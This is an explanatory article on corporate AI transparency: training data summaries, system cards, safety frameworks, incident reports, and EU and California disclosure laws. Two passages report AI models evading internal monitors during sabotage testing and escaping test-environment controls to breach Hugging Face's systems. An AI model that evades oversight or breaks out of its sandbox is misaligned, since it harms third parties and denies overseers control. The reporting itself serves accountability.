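# Transparency practices in corporate AI deployment: training data, safety testing and public reporting

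## What a company discloses about an AI system, and to whom

Transparency in corporate AI deployment means that companies disclose facts about the AI systems they build or use, and about how they do so. The main subjects are the data a company trained a model on, the tests it ran before release, and the failures found afterwards. Companies publish some of this information on public websites and give the rest to regulators, outside testers or paying customers, often in confidence.

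Most of the debate concerns foundation models, which are large models that a company trains on broad data and that it or others adapt to many uses. EU law calls the ones it regulates general-purpose AI models. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that trains and releases a model. A deployer is a company that uses a model, often another firm's, in its own products or operations. If a bank runs its customer chatbot on a model from OpenAI, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer.

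Outsiders ask for disclosure because they have few other ways to learn about an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an information asymmetry in which developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, but keep much of this private. Outsiders can't recover the information by repeating the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. The report accepts that a developer can have good reasons to keep its training data private, such as intellectual property and security, but points out that secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

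### The documents along a model's life

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has left a fairly full paper trail.

A training data summary is a public document describing the kinds and sources of data used to train a model. In its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI gives the period of its web crawling (roughly March 2013 to May 2026) and reports the highest size band for every kind of data. For text, that band is more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes most of the rest only by type, including material from partners and the conversations of ChatGPT users, subject to their privacy settings.

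During training and testing, the relevant document is the developer's safety framework, a published policy written earlier that applies to all its models and sets out which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, that Astra was its first model at this level. The evidence came from pre-deployment tests. In one, Astra took over a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened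 its safeguards, then concluded that they were sufficient. The company set the threshold, ran the tests and made the final judgement itself.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, also called a model card, that describes the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs past 70 pages. It includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which are third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test a model or review its safety claims). The card reports some unflattering findings, including that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, and that OpenAI judged it harder to monitor than its predecessor. The card has only one sentence on training data. Developers can also correct a card after release. On 22 September, OpenAI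 corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original evaluation, so people relying on the card had the wrong figures for up to 19 days.

Once customers are using a model, the developer can publish figures on usage, reports of misuse and accounts of particular failures, known as incident reports. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, tracks how much of this information 13 developers publish (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). A safety incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, though each law defines it differently.

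The example for an incident report has to be another OpenAI model. In July 2026, models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A full technical report followed on 26 August. The public learned only then that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, so the documents that a developer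 publishes when it releases a model would never have covered it.

### What transparency does not include

A company often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer because it does not know. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers cannot yet reliably trace how a given input leads to a given output in a model with billions or trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Products can still offer users some help. BAIR's *Responsible AI Initiative*, a playbook from Berkeley's AI research lab, separates signals such as citations and confidence levels, which help users decide whether to trust an answer, from the system cards and audits that serve governance and oversight.

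When a developer releases an open model, it publishes the weights (the model's learned parameters). Anyone can then run and alter the model, but the weights do not come with an account of the training data or safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Among developers with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

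Accountability requires someone with the power to impose consequences on a company for what it did, through a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. When OpenAI published its account of what happened, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, and it was still unclear whether OpenAI would face consequences.

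A company may publish a disclosure that is false, or one that is true but useless to the people who need it. Verification means checking that a disclosure is true, which requires different evidence from checking that it exists.

### Four audiences

Members of the public, including journalists, users, copyright holders and researchers without special access, can read only what a company publishes. A regulator has to decide whether the company has obeyed the law and can demand documents that the public never sees. A third-party evaluator needs access to the model or to internal records to check a safety claim. A business customer wants to know whether the model will work in its product and what could go wrong.

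Some of these readers get a more precise figure for a model's size than others. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to meet their duties under the AI Act, has tick-boxes showing who should receive each item. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, can ask for the number of parameters to two significant figures. National authorities and companies building on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Other items follow a similar pattern. The last column of the table shows what the EU's separate template for public training data summaries requires.

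| Item | AI Office (on request) | National authorities (on request) | Companies building on the model | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range | Not included |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included | Broad band |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included | Not included |
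| Maximum input size | Included | Not included | Included | Not included |

A regulator needs to know how much computation was used to train a model because some rules apply only above a computing threshold. A firm adding the model to its customer service software needs to know how long a document the model can take in, but has no use for the computation figure. A rival developer would like all the precise figures, since together they give a fair idea of how the model was made. The AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential.

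The form has no column for third-party evaluators, who see what the developer agrees to show them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis of that week ran to 91 pages, while the earlier warning signs were left to OpenAI's own report.

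### Starting from the reader's decision

A company that reports to different readers needs a way to choose what to tell each of them. *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a July 2026 draft from Partnership on AI, borrows the concept of materiality from financial reporting. Information is "material" if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Materiality therefore depends on the reader, since an investor is deciding where to put capital and a civil society group may be judging the company's effect on people. The draft advises companies to leave out immaterial items, even those a reporting standard lists, because long reports make important facts hard to find.

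An annex matches eight types of report to six groups of readers. Partnership on AI rates system cards as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, and as less central for investors and civil society. It rates incident reports as of limited use to those last two groups. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make the same case with a simple example: benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer and mean little to an investor. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, so the essay is not independent support.)

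The principle can require companies to disclose more than they do now. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public summary of training data should help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A photographer deciding whether to object needs to know whether a particular website is in the data. OpenAI describes the sites it crawled for Astra by category, such as "region-specific portals", but does not name them.

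It is weaker as a guide to safety information. The company judges what would influence its readers, and readers cannot ask for a fact they have no reason to suspect. Before July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have known to ask about the missed warning signs. The recommendations are written for financial and sustainability reports, where investors have had decades to work out what they want to know, and outsiders have had much less time to do the same for AI safety.

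### From voluntary documents to legal duties

The documents are older than the laws that now require some of them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as every electronic component does. The questions range from why someone created the dataset to who maintains it. The researchers tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others. After advice from outside lawyers, they also dropped questions directly about compliance with regulations. They stated that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

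An overlapping group of researchers followed with the model card, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) envisaged a card of one or two pages. Their main concern was that a good average score can hide poor results for some people. Researchers had recently found commercial systems that classified gender almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but got it wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. A model card would therefore break results down by group and state what the model was and was not for. Mitchell and colleagues also included a section on training data, but warned that it "may not be possible to provide in practice". Astra's card has 70-odd pages but only one sentence on data, which suggests they were right to expect difficulty with that section.

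For several years all of this disclosure was voluntary. From 2023 leading developers also made public commitments to governments on safety testing and reporting. The usual penalty for dropping or reinterpreting such a commitment is bad publicity. A legal duty lets an authority demand the information and punish a company that withholds it. EU duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and two California laws followed in January 2026. One covers training data. The other, SB 53, covers the safety practices of frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

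Some arrangements fall between voluntary and mandatory disclosure. A developer may choose whether to sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), but the AI Act's duties apply either way. A signatory agrees to keep its model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and to answer a business customer's request for necessary further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Signing is one way to show compliance with the Act, though the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management initiatives as voluntary, including the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025.

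## What training data disclosure can reveal

A reader cannot use OpenAI's summary for Astra to find out about a particular book, photograph or person. Other kinds of disclosure could provide this information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosure into five levels. At level 1, an outsider receives a description of the data, and at level 2, some form of access to the data itself.

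| Level | What the outsider receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of what the dataset contains and how the developer processed it | The number of training items, and whether any are under copyright |
| 1b | A description of how the developer obtained it | Licences, the names of data vendors, the pay of the people who labelled it |
| 2a | An answer to whether a given item is in it | "Yes" or "no" for one web page, book or code repository |
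| 2b | Part of the data | A random sample, or the prompts used to generate synthetic text |
| 2c | All of the data | Every file used for training, validation and testing |

A higher level of disclosure does not always include the lower ones. Someone with every file (2c) could work out most of what a description of the contents (1a) would cover, but could not tell from the files whether people consented to the data collection or what the labellers earned (1b).

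### What each aim requires

People ask for training data disclosure for several reasons, and Shen and colleagues work out the lowest level that would serve each.

Training data raises more than one privacy question. A customer who wants to avoid products built on personal data needs only a statement of whether the data contains any (1a). A person who wants to know whether their own name or face is in the data needs a way to ask, which Shen and colleagues call membership access (2a). They can prompt the model for their details and may discover a leak, but if they find none, they still cannot be sure that the developer excluded their details from the data. A regulator would have to inspect the dataset or wait for complaints.

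For copyright, a general statement is nearly useless to an individual author. Most, if not all, of the largest commercial language models trained on copyrighted works without permission, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of a state bill. An author therefore needs to ask about a specific work (2a), and only someone with access to the training data can check the answer. Level 1b covers whether the developer had a licence, which can matter more in court than whether the work was in the training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case brought by book authors, the judge held that training on the books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission. The judge did not extend this to the pirated copies among the more than seven million that Anthropic had downloaded, and the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

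A developer can show that it took some care over data quality by describing its sources and cleaning steps (1a and 1b), and a regulator could check by reading the cleaning code. Representativeness is harder to establish. An auditor who wants to know whether a medical dataset resembles a hospital's patients needs a large random sample (2b) or the whole dataset (2c). A balanced dataset is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model, because developers can give some examples more weight during training. Testing the finished model on each group, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards, is a more direct way to assess fairness.

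Benchmark scores are only valid if the model did not see the questions during training. The developer can state that it removed them (1a), but a researcher needs membership access (2a) to check for a particular question. Researchers can sometimes detect contamination from a model's behavior on a benchmark, but they cannot use that behavior to confirm that the data was clean.

To disclose how data workers were treated, a company must describe who did the work and on what terms (1b). Shen and colleagues cite reporting on Kenyan annotators whose work was traumatising and offered no job security. Nobody could discover such conditions by querying the model, so regulators would depend on complaints from workers and vendors to catch a false statement.

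Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a policy is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. They treat weak enforcement, and the question of whether companies change their behaviour, as separate problems. California's training data law, AB 2013, and the EU's summary template call for descriptions of training data. Individuals who want to protect their own data or creative work need membership access, a way to check whether specific items are in the training data, but Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires it. The gap is much smaller for licensing and labour, where a truthful description would be enough but is hard to check. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring companies to disclose more data, or researchers could find ways to verify a modest disclosure without seeing the data. The second option would suit companies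 better, but the technology is not ready.

### One illustrator, five levels

An illustrator who posted a drawing on a portfolio site in 2023 may want to know whether a developer trained an image model on it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) reports that in a survey for the UK government, 22% of artists said AI developers had used their work and 63% were unsure.

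A description of the contents (1a) might list copyrighted images from the public web, collected between two dates. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator asking about xAI's model Grok and concludes that a summary may give a source and a collection period. The illustrator can rule out a dataset if collection ended before a drawing was made, for example in 2022. If collection ended later, for example in 2025, the dataset may or may not include the drawing.

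A description of how the developer obtained the data (1b) might add that it crawled portfolio sites or bought images from a stock library. An illustrator who had sold the drawing through that library could then check the contract. They would have more reason to think the drawing was used, but no confirmation.

Membership access (2a) is the first level that deals with the drawing itself. Its usefulness depends on how the developer searches. Other people may have cropped, resized or re-saved the drawing before it reached the dataset. A search for the original file would miss those copies, so the developer might honestly but wrongly tell the illustrator that the drawing isn't there.

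A sample (2b) is less useful here than a query. If the developer published a random 1% of its images, a drawing that appeared once in the full dataset would have a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample. Finding it would prove that the drawing was in the dataset, but the illustrator could conclude almost nothing from not finding it.

With the whole dataset (2c), the illustrator could use image-matching software to look for the drawing and altered copies of it. The illustrator still could not be certain that the developer had released everything. A match also would not establish that the use was unlawful, since American courts have so far reached different conclusions about AI training.

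Some artists look for their work in datasets that third parties have made public. According to 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, a news report from Taiwan, a dataset of about 12 million images appeared in August 2026, scraped from Cara, an artists' site that opposes AI training on its users' work. A second dataset, of about 9 million image addresses, appeared two days later. It was at one point on Hugging Face, which declined to remove it because it contained only links and no copies of the images. An illustrator who finds a drawing in such a dataset knows that someone collected the drawing or its address, but not which company, if any, trained a model on it.

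### Why testing the model does not settle it

The illustrator could ignore the paperwork and try to make the model reproduce the drawing. A close copy would be strong evidence that the drawing was in the training data, but failure would prove little, because people cannot make a model reproduce everything it has memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which the model's weights store an item in some form, from extraction, in which the model outputs it.

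Apparent successes in extracting training data can also mislead. For text, researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they rule out coincidence. Cooper and colleagues easily passed this mark when they extracted an entire Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A different study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but it counted any match of five consecutive words. It also pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, so a book with 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have given away some of the wording. In a note on the study, Cooper accepts its longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine, but rejects the headline figure, which people preparing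 copyright lawsuits had been asking about citing.

Evidence extracted from a model has succeeded in court. According to Kochetkov, the evidence of memorisation in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case over song lyrics, came from prompting the model, not from any disclosure by OpenAI.

When a model does not reproduce an item, researchers can try a membership inference attack, a statistical test of whether the item was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how the first responds differently to items it has seen. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that these tests frequently flag items that were not in the training data but resemble something in it. This makes the tests much less useful to an illustrator whose style or subject is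 common.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. To convince a judge, the illustrator has to show that the test rarely accuses a developer wrongly. For a model *f*, an item *x* and a test score *T*, the false positive rate is

Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) falls in the range that counts as "used" | *f* trained without *x*].

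Measuring this probability means retraining the model without the drawing, probably many times. An outsider does not have the data or the training method, and could not afford the retraining anyway. Some researchers instead run the test on items published after training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer items also differ from older ones in other ways, such as mentioning later events, so the model may respond to the two differently even if it was trained on neither.

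Overlapping sources can also distort tests of whether a model trained on a particular work. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have written about "Leo Osborne". If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages. A test would then wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books. Reposts and imitations of a well-known drawing could have the same effect.

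Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular material: extraction of long verbatim passages, watermarks (statistical patterns added to a text before publication) and canaries. A canary is a random string that the owner plants in the material, for example as hidden text on a web page. If the owner picked it from *N* equally likely strings, and the model ranks it among the *k* most predictable, the chance of a false accusation is at most *k*/*N*. For a canary that ranks in the top 10 of 1,000, that chance is at most 1%. The calculation works because a meaningless string is unlikely to influence anything else on the web.

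This test doesn't work for a drawing posted in 2023 without a canary. A developer may also strip out hidden text when it cleans the data. If the test succeeds, it shows that the developer trained on the page's text, but it doesn't quite prove that the developer used the picture.

### Whether the list is accurate and complete

Someone checking a developer's list of training data has to ask whether the developer used everything it listed (precision) and whether it listed everything it used (recall). Suppose a company lists ten datasets but trained on only eight of them, plus four it didn't list. The list's precision is 80% (the company used eight of the ten listed) and its recall is 67% (the company listed eight of the twelve used).

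To check precision, an outsider can compare how the model responds to listed and unlisted data, though this is another membership test with the same weaknesses. Recall is harder to check because the outsider has to guess what is missing. A company also has more reason to be inaccurate about recall, since it would most like to omit the data most likely to provoke a lawsuit. The illustrator depends on recall, because a "no" can be wrong if the records the developer searched are incomplete.

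Honest companies also have to decide what data counts as used. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Anthropic kept some of its digital books for possible future use and never trained Claude on them. A list of everything the company held would have been a poor record of training because it would have included those books, but a list of only the training data would have omitted pirated copies for which the company could still be liable.

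It is unclear when a text counts as being in the training data. Shen and colleagues describe experiments in which language models reproduced a passage by piecing it together from fragments, although none of its word sequences was in the training data. A developer that searched only for exact wording could truthfully report that the passage was absent, even if it had trained its model on close paraphrases.

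### Proposals that go beyond summaries

Searchable indexes are the simplest proposal, and outsiders have begun to build them. *The Atlantic* runs a tool called AI Watchdog that lets musicians look up their songs, according to Mixmag's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used*. Washenko (2026) reported in *Investigation by The Atlantic reveals many millions of songs used for AI* that *The Atlantic*'s investigation found many millions of songs in use for AI training. Cara's founder is building an equivalent for images, called Lantern, with the person who made the first scrape and later apologised. Lantern would store a one-way fingerprint of each artwork and alert the artist when a match appeared in a newly public dataset. Its developers have not announced which repositories it will scan or how many matches it is likely to miss. These indexes cannot cover data that companies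 keep private.

Lawmakers have proposed that developers list the works they train on. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an itemised record of every copyrighted work used in training. In the United States, the proposed CLEAR Act would put notices about individual works in a public database. A public record would let an illustrator search for their work without asking anyone's permission, but it would also show competitors exactly what a developer had collected. A list of scraped pages could also draw attention to people who never expected their pages to be in it.

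Membership queries reveal less than disclosure of the whole dataset. The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let copyright owners ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring a developer to identify which of their works it used. The bill reached the House of Representatives in January 2026 after nearly two years in the Senate, according to *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House* (Robertson, 2026).

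California's AB 412 would have let rights owners ask a developer which of their works it had used, without going to court. Owners would have had to prove their identity and give registration numbers for their works, and the developer would have had 30 days to reply with a list of those it had used. Its search would have had to find substantially similar copies, including cropped and resized ones. An owner who received no proper reply could have sued for $1,000 per violation, with each further day of delay counting as another violation. CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026) records that earlier versions of the bill allowed developers only 7 days but had rights owners supply the fingerprints for matching, while later versions left the matching to the developer. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026.

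Industry opponents called AB 412 unworkable, costly for small firms and a threat to confidential information. They also warned that anyone who had ever posted a comment online could make a claim, since copyright arises automatically. That objection is weak because the bill covered only works registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, along with some older sound recordings. That limit would also have excluded an illustrator who had never registered the drawing. The objection about cost is stronger because developers would need to search enormous collections for altered copies in several formats and would face penalties for an incomplete reply. The illustrators' group that sponsored the bill answered that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure artists whose work they had not used.

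Queries can also harm privacy. Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on hospital discharge records. If anyone could ask whether a medical model was trained on a named patient's discharge record, a "yes" would reveal that the patient had been in hospital. A query system for personal data therefore needs to check who is asking.

Kochetkov suggests keeping the detailed record from the public. The developer would log each work it took in, with the date and its legal basis for using the work. An independent auditor would inspect the log and report to a regulator, while the public would see only totals. This protects trade secrets and lets someone outside the company check for omissions, but the illustrator would have to trust the auditor. Kochetkov models the auditor on the trustee who monitored Google's dealings with French publishers. That trustee reported that Google made its payment offers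 without ever explaining how it had calculated them, so an auditor would need firm rights to information.

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust developers. A developer would first commit to a dataset by publishing a code that fixes its contents without revealing them. It would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without disclosing the underlying data. If the proof covered every training step, it could show that the developer had used no data outside the committed dataset. The obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

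Proofs that require less computation establish less. Liang and colleagues can prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds, but they certify the model's score on text chosen by an auditor, not the data used to train it. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to tie a model to an approved dataset, such as a set of medical records, without proving every step of training. Such a proof supports the claim that a developer used the approved dataset, but does not show whether the developer also used other data.

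Cryptographic methods also depend on exact matches. The code for an image file changes completely if someone crops the image or saves it in another format. A developer could prove that the illustrator's original file was not in its dataset and still have trained on a resized copy of the drawing.

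## Training data laws and what companies have published

The two main training data laws, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require developers to provide only a written description of their data. Under the AI Act, developers fill in an official template, and a regulator can fine them if they don't. AB 2013 has no template and doesn't specify who enforces it.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The AI Office was responsible for writing a template for the summary, and finished it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the requirement took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of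 Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page Word document with three sections, the second of which has six parts.

| Part of the template | What the provider reports |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name and contact details, the models covered, the kinds of data (such as text or images) and the amount of each in broad bands |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The main datasets that anyone can download |
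| 2.2 Private datasets | Data it licensed from rights holders or obtained from other third parties |
| 2.3 Crawled and scraped data | The names of its crawlers, the collection period and the main websites |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on data from the users of its products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether it trained on the output of AI models, and which ones |
| 2.6 Other data | Anything that does not fit above |
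| 3. Data processing | How it respects opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it removes illegal content |

The field for crawled websites matters most to rights holders. A provider has to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. MLex, in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over how far this requirement reaches. A newspaper could reasonably expect to find its site on the list, but even a correctly filled-in list would probably omit an illustrator's small personal site.

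Providers must disclose much less about licensed data. Bria AI trained its image model Bria 3.2 only on licensed material, so it could complete the form while revealing relatively little. A provider that used synthetic data must identify the models that generated it, in separate fields for models on the market and models that are not. A reader could use those fields to check whether a company had trained its model on a competitor's output.

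The template covers every stage of training, from initial training to the final adjustments to a model's behaviour. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, welcomes this but objects to the template's broad size bands. Open Future had proposed exact figures in its own blueprint.

The Act gives companies some room to be vague. A photographer asking for a list of websites and a company refusing to provide one can both cite Recital 107, under which the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights but should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

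The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover.

### California's twelve topics

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites before they offer a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to Californians. The duty also covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must include:

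1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
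8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data.

A developer can answer five of the twelve topics (5 to 8 and 12) with a yes or no, and does not have to list individual works. The statute does not define "high-level summary", and the twelve topics are a minimum, so a developer cannot be certain how much detail is enough.

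In other respects, the California law reaches further than the EU's. Popular AI notes that it has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models, and that it applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system as well as to the original developer. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to a federal entity.

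AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the attorney general may choose to enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. California appears to be preparing to enforce AB 2013, but how effective the law is will depend on how much effort the attorney general's office puts in.

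OpenAI's California document describes the company's systems as a group. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. xAI also lists broad categories of sources. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court cited OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had complied without apparent difficulty. The citation would be evidence that both companies had published something, but the court did not have to decide whether the published material was accurate or useful.

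OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra covers only that model and gives more information about it than the company's California document does. In the EU summary, OpenAI gives March 2013 as the start of web crawling, about five years before the date in the California document. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date presumably refers to pages that someone else had archived.

### Grading the EU summaries

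The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, searches for the EU summaries and gives each one a letter grade for transparency and another for usefulness. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether readers can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it.

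The grades are based on 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave a contact. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by importance. The Lab then averages the scores within each section of the form and across the sections.

The evaluators have access only to the published documents, not the training data, so they can spot a contradiction or a missing answer but cannot tell whether a plausible answer is true. In the first round, one researcher scored each summary and a second reviewed the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than if they had scored the summaries separately and agreed.

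In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 with a similar structure but a different title. Microsoft responded to the template's question about whether public data went into the model by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. The best summary, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% and 97%.

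Some large companies had published a paragraph or two on training data elsewhere. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* said the passage in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro fell short of even the diluted template. In March, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries.

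Most of the large developers had started publishing summaries of their training data by 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By 2 December, the Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the Lab had graded. It listed another 46 models as needing a summary, but the Lab could not find one for any of them.

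The number of summaries doubled in four months, but coverage did not improve. The Lab found summaries for 39 of 59 entries in August (66%) and for 80 of 126 in December (63%). Neither percentage is a true compliance rate. Twenty of the 80 summaries are Microsoft's, including some for models from 2023 that do not need one until August 2027. The list of missing summaries is a preliminary judgement, and one summary can legitimately cover several related models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is on neither the list of summaries found nor the list of missing ones.

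The next table shows the December grades of two small open developers and four of the largest companies. The small developers are Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed text, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
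| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

Part of the gap comes from the method. The Lab skips questions that do not apply, so a developer that did not crawl the web cannot lose marks for failing to name crawled sites. A company that trains on public datasets also has less to explain and less reason to fear that disclosure will lead to a lawsuit. The exercise is therefore harder for the large companies.

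That does not justify the whole difference, since some of the missing facts would be easy to supply. IBM was among the most open companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the tracker lists four of its required summaries as missing and none as published.

### What the summaries leave out

As of August, the Lab had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's summary for Astra, published in September, does not name them either. This omission defeats the template's purpose more directly than any other, because a site owner whose site is not named cannot tell whether the provider used it.

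Most providers named Common Crawl without specifying a release. Common Crawl periodically publishes a new release of archived web pages, and anyone can check which pages it contains. If a provider named the releases it used, site owners could look for their own pages in them. Finding a page would not show that the provider kept it after filtering, but site owners would learn much more than they can from the name Common Crawl alone.

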